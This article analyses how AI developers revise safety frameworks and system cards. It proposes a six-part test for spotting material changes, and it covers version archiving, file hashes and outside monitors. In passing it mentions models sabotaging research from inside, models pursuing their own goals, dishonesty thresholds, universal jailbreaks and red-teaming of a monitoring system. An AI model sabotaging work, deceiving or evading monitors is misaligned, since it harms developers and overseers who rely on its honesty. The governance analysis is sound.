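# Making Substantive Changes Visible When AI Safety Frameworks and System Cards Are Revised

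## Safety frameworks, system cards and how they are revised

A safety framework is a standing document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report that the developer publishes with a particular model. It covers the tests, the safeguards and how dangerous the developer judges the model to be. Developers revise their frameworks as they learn more, and each new model comes with a new card whose conclusions may differ from those of the last one. Someone who reads only the newest document usually cannot tell what the developer promised or believed before.

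Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All twelve companies included a passage on how they would update theirs.

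### A commitment and a risk judgment

Most frameworks rest on conditional commitments, in which the developer promises to take certain measures if a model has certain capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to having safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys any model with "High" capability. High is a capability threshold, which in biology and chemistry means roughly that the model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

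From here on, a commitment means any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A material change alters what a commitment requires, who must do it, when, how strongly it binds, what disclosure it involves or what consequences follow. For example, if OpenAI replaced "must" with "may" in a commitment, the sentence would look much the same but bind the company to much less.

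A risk judgment is the developer's stated conclusion on whether a model has reached a threshold or poses an acceptable risk. For example, Anthropic (2026) recorded on its policy's web page that it had determined in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which concerned the ability to automate entry-level AI research. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how it had mitigated them. Anthropic added that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A risk judgment therefore includes a degree of confidence as well as a conclusion, and the developer can revise either.

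A developer's obligations can change without a revision to its framework when its judgment about a model changes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "Critical" abilities in cybersecurity, the level above High. By 1 September, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

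Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which are periodic assessments that cover several models and are not tied to a release. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company aims to hold these reports to a higher standard of thoroughness than its system cards. The introduction to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on changes to the company's policy since the previous report.

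### Who relies on these documents

Regulators increasingly need to know which version of a framework is in force. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces parts of the law in California, New York and the European Union back to the companies' frameworks, and California and the EU now attach duties to revising them. Outside auditors check whether a developer does what it has said it will do. Researchers score frameworks against one another, and a score for a superseded version doesn't reflect the developer's current commitments. Employees need the right version too. At Anthropic, for example, a policy lets staff report suspected breaches of the framework, and whether something was a breach depends on which version was in force that day.

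Journalists cover these documents as news. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new Preparedness Framework was on the way. Companies that build products on a model have an interest in knowing which safeguards the developer means to keep, but it is unclear how many of them read the frameworks.

In *Silent Revision*, a study of every public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, Zhu (2026) pointed out that anyone who works from the current text alone takes each unnoticed change as the new baseline. For example, xAI's December 2025 framework set a numerical condition for deployment, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. The June 2026 version replaced that number with a general criterion of acceptable risk. An auditor who has the December text can run the test and report whether xAI met that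 condition, but one who has only the June text may not know there was ever a number and has to argue about what "acceptable" means.

### The main frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The dates below come from Zhu's list of versions.

| Developer | Document | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 Sept 2023); 2.0 (15 Oct 2024); 2.1 (31 March 2025); 2.2 (14 May 2025); 3.0 (24 Feb 2026); 3.1 (2 April 2026); 3.2 (29 April 2026); 3.3 (26 May 2026); 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
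| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 Dec 2023); 2 (15 April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024); 2.0 (4 Feb 2025); 3.0 (22 Sept 2025); 3.1 (17 April 2026) |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, then Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025); 2 (7 April 2026) |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | 1 (8 Feb 2025); second version (Feb 2026) |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, then Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025); 20 Aug 2025; 30 Dec 2025; 30 June 2026 |

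The pace of revision varies widely between companies. Anthropic issued five versions in less than five months of 2026, while OpenAI published version 2 sixteen months after its Beta. Meta and xAI also renamed their documents, so a search for the old title may not lead to the current text.

Zhu's list stops in September 2026. Since then, Anthropic does not appear to have released a version after 3.4, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the successor that Constantin described, though an unannounced release is possible. On the day of that press report, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the early evidence on Astra and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. For Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, the table is current only to September.

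It also leaves out two kinds of revision. The first is the same-label re-upload, in which a developer replaces a file with altered text under the same version name or web address. Zhu found nine of these. The second is revision through companion documents, which contain some of the commitments. OpenAI (2026) published one on 28 May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Its title, Frontier Governance Framework, is also the title of Microsoft's main document.

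Anthropic has a compliance framework and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old wording of each goal that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully changed, with the date the company set it. One entry is a February 2026 goal on finding ways around the company's own safeguards, which Anthropic completed on 6 October and removed from the Roadmap on 19 October.

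### Four forms of revision account

A revision account is a developer's published statement of what changed. In its policy, Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous version in a changelog. Zhu sorted the accounts for nineteen revisions (those in the table plus one by the Korean company Naver) into four forms.

- A redline is a copy of the document in which the developer marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions. The redline for version 3.1 has fifteen marked passages; Zhu judged six of them editorial and traced the other nine to five material changes, a sorting that each reader of a redline has to do alone.
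- An itemised account is a list of individual changes (six revisions). One line in Meta's 2026 changelog records that the measure for its High threshold went from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- A narrative account describes the revision in prose, typically in an announcement post (four revisions). Anthropic's changelog entry for version 3.0 runs to two sentences: the update is a comprehensive rewrite, and a linked post has the summary and the thinking behind it.
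- The last form is no account at all. All four cases are xAI's, among them the revision in which the MASK number disappeared.

A developer may publish differing accounts of the same revision. For version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic described two updates on its web page and wrote that neither significantly changed the substance. In the policy's changelog, it also listed a third point, about how it uses internal feedback on risk reports, and acknowledged that the change to one threshold involved "some substantive changes".

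### Disclosed, noticed, understood

Anyone with both versions of a document and the developer's account of the revision can, at least in principle, check whether the developer disclosed a change. Zhu did this for eight revisions and found that the developers' accounts failed to identify most material changes. A silent change is one that the account does not identify. The term does not imply that the omission was deliberate, since people who write changelogs can overlook things.

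Readers can miss a change even when the developer lists it, and outsiders can catch one that the developer never mentioned. For example, the Midas Project, a nonprofit, keeps a public log of edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

Readers who notice a change may still not understand which way it went or how much it mattered. Microsoft's 2026 changelog lists "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The company had moved its explicit discussion of how to improve the framework from every six months to at least every twelve. A careful reader of the changelog could tell that the interval had changed, but not that it had doubled.

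Anthropic's version 3.0 had a different problem, an ambiguous threshold. It referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, and readers pointed out that this needed clarifying. It could mean that AI systems were improving twice as fast or that researchers had become twice as productive. These are different thresholds, because doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, then revised the threshold again in version 3.4, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

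How much a change matters is the hardest thing to convey, partly because readers see the developer's own label first. Anthropic called version 2.2 a minor revision, which changed only one footnote. The footnote specified which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of stricter protections against theft, had to stop. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all state-compromised insiders, and sophisticated insiders as well. The company published a redline and gave its reasons, which is about as full as disclosure gets, but a reader who relied on the word "minor" would still have missed that the standard now covered fewer attackers.

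Sometimes a developer discloses a change clearly and readers understand it, but they still disagree about whether it is a good idea. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would handle the risk of AI-driven persuasion outside the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi noted the change, revisited the first version's threshold for persuasion and rejected OpenAI's argument for dropping it.

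A revision that weakens a commitment on paper can also be a correction. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to testing its models every three months, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. The explanation is plausible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. Readers can judge it because the changelog gives the old interval, the new one and the reason together.

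The verdict on a single document is often mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, calls version 2 more sensibly structured than the Beta and much better on the dangers of misaligned models inside the company. But it finds the sections on safeguards too vague about the level of assurance to amount to much of a commitment.

The argument over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy concerned a more basic commitment. GovAI describes the original policy as committing the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which defends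 the change, adds that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its commitments, but grants that readers could easily have thought they were binding.

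## Deciding which changes are substantive

A developer that revises its framework has to decide which edits to point out, and anyone checking the revision has to decide which ones the developer should have pointed out. Both need a test that doesn't depend on whether they like the change. Zhu provides a detailed test that examines one commitment at a time. The reader takes a passage from the old version, finds its counterpart in the new one, and checks whether the obligation differs in any of six ways. All the examples below are real except the one on disclosure.

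| Dimension | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which models, risks or attackers does the commitment cover? | Meta cut the words "match or" from its scope statement, which dropped models that only match the existing frontier |
| Threshold or trigger | What result or event sets the commitment off? | xAI replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with a general criterion |
| Actor | Who has to act, and is an outsider involved? | xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards |
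| Strength | How firmly does the developer bind itself? | A safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) went from "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Disclosure | What will the developer publish, to whom and when? | Invented: a promise to publish test results becomes a promise to show them to a regulator |
| Consequence | What must happen after a given result? | Anthropic went from a commitment to "pause the scaling" of models to one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" |

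If none of the six has changed, the edit is not substantive. This covers rewording that doesn't make a statement stronger or weaker, reorganisation, corrected typos and updated cross-references. A substantive change may be for the better or the worse.

The wording of a commitment has four levels of strength. The strongest level includes "must", "will" and "commit to". It also includes plain descriptions of current practice, such as "we test every model", because readers of a policy take them as standing commitments. The second level includes "intend to", "aim to" and "expect to", the third includes "may", "could" and "consider", and the weakest includes "recommend" and "encourage". Moving a statement from one level to another is a material change, but replacing "must" with "will" is not, because both are in the strongest level.

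Zhu rejected using this scale alone because most of the material changes in the study were of other kinds. Zhu also rejected counting every edit, because that would mix changed obligations with rewording. Scoring each version against an outside rubric was rejected too, because it would measure how good a framework is rather than what changed in it.

Lists need a separate rule, based on how the developer introduces the items. If a developer promises to cover certain things "including" A, B and C, the list may be incomplete, but the developer has committed to all three, so dropping one is material. If the developer writes "for example", "e.g." or "such as", the items only illustrate a rule that stands without them, so dropping one is not material. Anthropic's 2025 policy contains both kinds of list. It lists the groups of attackers that Anthropic's security must withstand, so deleting "corporate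 espionage teams" would change the commitment. It also requires Anthropic to fix breaches of its safeguards quickly and gives "rapid vulnerability patching" as an example technique, which Anthropic could delete without changing the requirement.

### The insider footnote in Anthropic's version 2.2

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a one-footnote revision from May 2025 that Anthropic called minor, is a useful case for trying the test. The ASL-3 Security Standard requires Anthropic to protect its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, against theft by most attackers. The main text lists the attackers that the standard covers, and the footnote is attached to the words "internal employees". Anthropic did not change the list.

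In the footnote to version 2.1, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk". In version 2.2, it promised only to "mitigate basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". It defined a basic insider as someone with no permanent or temporary access to "systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider as someone who has permanent access or can request temporary access. Skill is not part of either definition, so an unskilled employee with permanent access counts as sophisticated.

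The change is material because it clearly narrows the scope of the commitment. A reader who compared only the verbs would miss it, since both versions use "will."

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The standard applies to models that reach either of two thresholds. The first is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards in general) than through theft. The second is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For this threshold, the company mainly worried that a model would sabotage its work from the inside, which requires no theft.

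Critics disputed both arguments. A model stolen for its commercial value could spread to people who would misuse it, and a model that can automate research could speed up a less careful developer that got hold of it. The standard also has to be good enough until a model reaches the next threshold, so it would eventually protect models much more capable than the first ones to need it. Outside attackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that is not secure against its own staff may not be secure against organised criminals, whom the standard still covers.

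Much of this disagreement depends on how many people have this access. Anthropic wrote of a "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft, while the critics suspected that the definition covered a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic didn't give a figure, though even a rough percentage would have helped a lot to settle whether the change was minor.

The revision's timing caused at least as much suspicion as its substance. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections eight days after the revision took effect. Critics inferred that its security might have met the new standard but not the old one, which could have put the company in breach before it changed the text. They conceded that the explanation could be innocent. For example, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep up. Nobody has shown a breach,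 but Anthropic did not explain the timing in the changelog.

The discussion that followed also included a partial defence of late changes, which was that a developer learns more about a risk as it gets closer and may reasonably conclude that a less strict standard is enough. The reply was that published policies are useful partly because outsiders can object to them in advance, and a company that changes a rule just before applying it leaves them no time to do so. One suggestion was a short public comment period before a change takes effect. Developers could still relax their standards, but others would have a chance to object first.

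Six months later, the footnote turned out to matter for a group that the changelog had not mentioned. In November 2025, Habryka argued on the online forum LessWrong that Anthropic was probably violating its policy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, and Habryka thought a corporate espionage team at one of them could extract the weights if a senior executive backed it. The standard includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covers.

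Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, replied that this scenario was out of scope and that the May update made this clear. Habryka reported that Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, had pointed to the same update. On this reading, some people at a cloud provider are insiders. Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Karnofsky cited a US government definition to support the wider reading, but said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. It later emerged that Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, whereas the footnote refers to access to systems that process them. He was "not sure (even after asking around) why this is worded the way it is".

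Anthropic had labelled the change minor, but half a year after the revision, an outsider and an Anthropic employee could not agree on whom the footnote excluded.

### xAI's dishonesty threshold

xAI's removal of its one-in-two limit on dishonesty is easier to classify. In December 2025 the company had planned to add thresholds based on other tests. In the June 2026 version, it instead applies a criterion with "a margin of security" to each risk it has identified, "to determine whether each identified systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable". The threshold is different, so the change is material, and Zhu coded it as a weakening.

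The new criterion has some merit because it covers every risk that xAI has identified. Under the old one, a model could be dishonest 49% of the time and still meet the condition, and a test of honesty reveals little about most other dangers. If xAI applied the new criterion strictly, it might hold back a model that the old number would have let through. An honest account of the revision would mention both that it widened what the criterion covers and that it removed the number an outsider could check.

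### Hard cases

A revision often weakens a commitment in one way and strengthens it in another. Zhu codes such a change as a weakening and flags it as mixed. That works for a statistical study, in which each change needs a single code, but it works poorly for a changelog. When Meta began to allow the release of models at its High threshold in 2026, it also began to require "strong additional evidence" that their mitigations would withstand deliberate attacks. Readers need to know about both changes, especially that Meta now allows these releases. The developer should list the two changes separately and let readers decide how they balance.

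Anthropic had originally promised to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, it replaced that promise with a general commitment to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It disclosed both the removal and the addition in the changelog at the back of the policy. On its web page, which was easier to find, it mentioned only the new commitment, under the heading "minor updates".

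When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Obsolete later updated the article to say that the web page did not explicitly highlight the change, but that a redline linked from the page discussed it, so readers had to open the redline to find the disclosure.

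Clarifications are hard to classify because the developer usually believes that they change nothing. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had replaced the tasks in one of its evaluations without revising its policy, although an ambiguity in the text "could be interpreted as also requiring a policy update". Version 2.0 resolved the ambiguity by no longer prescribing particular evaluations. Under the 2025 versions, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides how to interpret any unintentional ambiguity, and the company aims to clarify the text in the next update. This is a sensible way to settle such questions inside a company, but it allows the developer to choose the less demanding interpretation, act on it and later write it into the policy as a clarification.

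Zhu's six dimensions do not settle this case, because applying them requires knowing what the old text required. A workable extension is to treat a clarification as material if a reasonable reader could have read the old text as requiring more. The developer should then state both readings and say which one it has adopted. Anthropic did this well in version 3.1, when it set out the two meanings of its threshold on AI progress. People may disagree about whether a reading is reasonable, but the best evidence that it is reasonable is that informed people held it before the developer ruled it out, as with Habryka's reading of "insiders".

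Several small edits can also combine into a substantive change. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached it if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model has "been used" in this way, removes the "2x", and replaces "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates". Under the rule on lists, deleting the "2x" would not be material by itself, because it was only an example. Zhu nevertheless coded the passage as weakened because it had lost its numerical anchor. That seems right, but it requires judgment beyond the rule on lists.

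The deletion of "can or" may matter more than the lost number. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it was capable of such acceleration, but on a plain reading of the new wording, it crosses only once somebody has used it that way. Someone who checks the three edits separately could pass each as tidying, so reviewers need to compare the whole sentence before and after the revision.

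The same thing can happen across several revisions. When a developer revises as often as Anthropic did in 2026, comparing each version only with the one before it can make a large change look like several small ones. Also comparing the newest version with the one in force a year earlier would show the total change.

Finally, a developer may change its text without changing what it does. In version 3.1 of its policy, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even when not required to, and explained that this had always been true. This is probably the "permissive sentence" in that revision that Zhu counted as editorial. That classification is reasonable because the addition did not change Anthropic's obligations.

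Weakening a promise is a substantive change even if the developer carries on as before. In announcing its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic wrote that it would continue to improve its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats", although its standard had just stopped covering those insiders. The company's security may well have stayed the same or improved. The change to the footnote was still material, because Anthropic could later stop this work without failing the standard or having to announce a revision. The entry on the changed text can note that the developer's practice hasn't changed, but that isn't a reason to leave the entry out.

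### Who should decide

The developer is the obvious candidate to decide which changes are substantive. It knows why it made each edit, and it has facts that outsiders lack, such as the number of employees with access to the weights. But it also has an interest in making changes look small. On its web page, Anthropic described versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.1 as "minor". Version 2.1 added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and split another threshold in two.

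The label "minor" may be sincere, because it can describe the amount of text changed, the effect on risk or the effect on the developer's obligations. The insider footnote was minor in length and, if Anthropic was right about how the harm would come about, in its effect on risk. But it was not a minor change to the obligation, because it removed a whole class of people from the standard. Anyone who doubted Anthropic's account of the risk needed to know first that the obligation had changed, and the label gave them a reason not to look. A developer can avoid this problem by stating which of the six dimensions changed before giving an opinion on how much the change matters.

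If developers had to flag every change to a fixed list of sections, they couldn't play down a change by deciding it wasn't substantive. US drug labelling works roughly like this, and manufacturers must flag changes to a set list of major sections. But safety frameworks don't have a stable layout. The insider exclusion was in a footnote, and Anthropic's detailed definitions of its thresholds were in an appendix. After a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, many old sections have no counterpart. The list would also miss a commitment that moved to a companion document, and it would flag a corrected typo in a listed section. A list of subjects would last longer. It could include the thresholds, the attackers that security must withstand, and what the developer must do when a model crosses a threshold.

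Outside readers have no stake in making the developer look good, and they may agree quite well on whether a commitment changed. Two AI models that recoded a sample for Zhu matched the study's materiality decisions almost perfectly, although no second person coded the changes independently. Individual cases are still open to dispute. For example, Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g." in one definition in its framework, which turned a complete list of the ways a catastrophic outcome could count as new into a set of examples. Zhu judged this change not material, but one could argue from Zhu's own rule on lists that it was, because it gives Meta more room to decide what counts.

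Readers disagree much more about what a passage means. Habryka was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would side with him about the word "insider", while Karnofsky was still not convinced that his own reading was the unusual one. Outsiders also tend to get involved late, and reading this closely takes a lot of unpaid time.

It is probably best for the developer to apply the six-part test to every commitment it has edited and publish the results, keeping its view of their importance separate. Outsiders could then check the results against the old and new texts. Requiring the developer to report on a short list of subjects every time, even when nothing has changed, would limit its discretion. When in doubt, the developer should include the change. Too many trivial entries would bury the important ones, but a single line about who counts as an insider would have taken little time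 to read.

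## Keeping every version available and tracking edits from outside

Readers need both the old text and the new one to apply the six-part test, and many have only the new one. They also need to know which text came first, when each was in force and whether the developer has altered either since publishing it. A developer can meet these needs by giving every version a unique number, an effective date, a permanent web address, a link to the version it replaced and a file fingerprint.

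The version number has to change whenever the file does, even for a typo. A correction can get a smaller increment, such as from 2.2 to 2.2.1, so that nobody mistakes it for a revision. The effective date can differ from the publication date. The monitoring service ConductAtlas, in its *AI governance observatory*, logged a new version of Anthropic's Usage Policy on 9 October 2026 that would not take effect until 12 November, about five weeks later.

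One web address can always lead to the current version, but each version also needs its own address. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of computational linguistics papers, has a similar rule. Under *Requesting Corrections*, it keeps the original PDF online after authors revise a paper, links to both files, and notes the revision on the paper's landing page. The notice belongs there because stamping "superseded" on the old file would alter the document the archive is meant to preserve.

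The fingerprint is usually a SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters that a standard program computes from the contents of a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has publicly produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a journalist's copy has the same hash that the developer published, it is almost certainly identical to the developer's file.

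A developer could replace a file and its listed hash together, so the hash alone doesn't prove when the developer published the file. Somebody else has to hold a copy of the hash from that time, such as a regulator or the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages. A different hash also doesn't prove that a commitment has changed, because exporting the same text to PDF twice can change the hash.

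Zhu published a list of hashes for the frameworks analysed in *Silent Revision*, so anyone can download a framework from the developer's site, compute its hash and check whether it is the file Zhu used. Meta's first framework and the file that later replaced it are both labelled version 1.1, but the hash listed for the first begins with 9fa301d and the hash of the second begins with 8f88ef3.

### Files replaced under the same label

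Zhu found nine same-label re-uploads, involving eight documents from seven companies. For seven of the eight documents, Zhu got the original file from the Internet Archive, not the developer. Without the archive, most of these replacements would have been very hard to prove.

Most of the edits were harmless. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, OpenAI changed some dashes and commas, and Microsoft fixed characters that had displayed wrongly. In another replacement, Google DeepMind added a page recording that it had corrected a link, so readers of the new file could tell that something had changed. xAI's edit is more debatable. Two days after the date of its August 2025 framework, a new file omitted "AISI", an abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from the organisations with which xAI had identified topics for its biological weapons filter. Zhu judged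 this not material, though it changed the account of who had been involved.

Meta's original file dates from 3 February 2025 and its replacement from 28 March. The replacement contained the only two changes that Zhu judged material. One of them was the narrower scope statement, which no longer covered models that only match the existing frontier.

The other material change affected when Meta would refuse to release a model. The original trigger referred to "a catastrophic outcome", and the new one referred to "a threat scenario". A scenario is a particular way somebody might use AI to cause such an outcome, so on a plain reading, the new wording could fail to cover a model that helped cause the same harm in a way Meta hadn't described.

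Meta published no account of either change. Two researchers could both correctly cite "Meta's Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1" and mean documents with different obligations. Zhu's archive has a sensible rule of giving the replacement its own entry and keeping the earlier one.

### Withdrawn versions and companion documents

Sometimes a developer keeps a changelog available but not the earlier versions it describes. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it wrote to meet its legal obligations, went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. The latest includes an itemised changelog for all four, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal where it hosts the framework.

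The missing texts matter because the entries are general. In March 2026, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories of systemic risk "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The tiers could have become stricter, looser or some of each. In June it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A reader would need the December and March texts, which Zhu could not retrieve, to find out what either entry meant in practice.

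Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical article about several developers, describes this framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines risk tiers but attaches no binding mitigations to them. Gallagher objects that the detailed policy is voluntary while the legally binding document is vague. If that is right, losing the withdrawn versions is more serious than it first appears, because a regulator would have judged Anthropic against them at the time.

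Companion documents also make it harder to tell whether a developer has dropped a commitment or moved it. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to developing plans for auditing its security program. It expected the plans to include independent validation of its risk assessments, sample-based checks of whether its controls worked, and tests by well-known outside experts. Version 3.0 does not include this commitment. Zhu found its nearest counterpart in the compliance framework, which describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

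Anthropic's commitment to the audits moved to its compliance framework and lost much of its detail. Somebody who compared only the two versions of the policy would conclude that Anthropic had abandoned the audits altogether, and the company's announcement of version 3.0 did not connect the policy to the compliance framework. Across all the companies, Zhu counted eight commitments that survived only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations. The developers' accounts failed to fully identify six of those moves.

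The documents can also become inconsistent. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in version 3.4 of its policy on 8 July 2026, but did not revise the compliance framework to match until 24 July. For sixteen days, the two documents gave different thresholds. Developers should therefore list, in each version of a framework, the versions of the companion documents in force at the same time. When they move a commitment, they should leave a note in its old place saying where it went.

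### Edits to published system cards

System cards also need archived versions and edit tracking, even though each card describes one model at one time. Anthropic and OpenAI both edit their cards after publication, sometimes within a day.

Anthropic puts a dated changelog near the front of a system card's PDF and leaves the original date on the cover. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and corrected it on 8 April. It removed a quotation it had attributed to the new model, which came from an older one, Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed its description of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

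The risk report on the same model needed a more serious correction. On 10 April, Anthropic clarified in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a safeguard, had covered one key component of a monitoring system and not the whole system. A reader of the first version would have thought the evidence for that safeguard was stronger than it was. The first version has a different web address, so readers can compare the two. But both covers are dated 7 April 2026 and neither has a version number, so someone who opened only the earlier file would have no sign that a correction existed.

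Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how well such an entry can work. Anthropic published the card on 9 June, and on 25 June it changed the alignment risk stated in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. The entry gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason in one sentence, so anyone who had quoted the summary during the sixteen days it was wrong could see exactly what to fix.

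An earlier entry for the same card, from 11 June, is harder to use. Anthropic had changed the product as well as its description, because the model's safeguards now responded differently to requests involving the development of frontier language models. The entry describes how the new safeguard passes such requests to an Opus model, but not what the old one did. It is also listed last, after American spellings and minor formatting. Anthropic did keep the discussion of how the original safeguard might have affected the model's welfare, and noted that it referred to the earlier version.

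OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log at the top of its web page. The card came out on 3 September, and the log has entries from 9, 22 and 29 September. On 9 September the company expanded on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also removed a chart comparing two metrics "to reduce confusion". On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how models handle health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The log gives neither the old scores nor the new ones, so readers can't tell from the entry whether the original scores were too high or too low.

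OpenAI has also used other methods. It published its GPT-5.5 card on 23 April 2026, updated it the next day with information on safeguards for the API (the service through which other companies' software uses the model), and added a one-line notice of the update. It also publishes some later changes as separate documents. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of 29 October 2026, and an addendum to the Astra card for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. A reader who checks only the log on the original card could miss these.

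Keeping the first version of a card also preserves the scores published at launch. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from the scores it published at launch. If the company overwrote an older model's launch card, the original scores could be lost.

### Outside monitors and false alarms

Few readers will check every framework and system card for changes each day, but two outside monitors do some of this work. The Midas Project's Watchtower logs policy edits and, as Gallagher explains, also tracks apparent breaches of the policies.

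Tracking breaches requires people who ask questions. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a test of abstract reasoning. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the release, Google published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher took this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro all along. Software that only compares texts would have found nothing that week, because the complaint concerned a missing document.

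ConductAtlas is mostly automated. According to *How the archive is captured and verified*, its software fetches each document daily and computes a SHA-256 hash. If the hash hasn't changed, the software records only that it checked. Otherwise, it compares the texts, saves the new version with the time and address, and has Anthropic's Claude models classify the change and rate its severity. The comparison is supposed to filter out changing page content unrelated to the policy.

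Tracking edits from outside doesn't always reveal substantive changes. On 6 July 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework. The changes it had detected were the word "Loading…" next to a share button and a missing title line. The page it had captured was an eight-sentence announcement with a link to the framework, so OpenAI could have rewritten the framework without the comparison showing any change.

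Two months later, ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed several system cards from the list on its safety page. The list was shorter because the page now had a "Load more" button, and the missing links were probably behind it.

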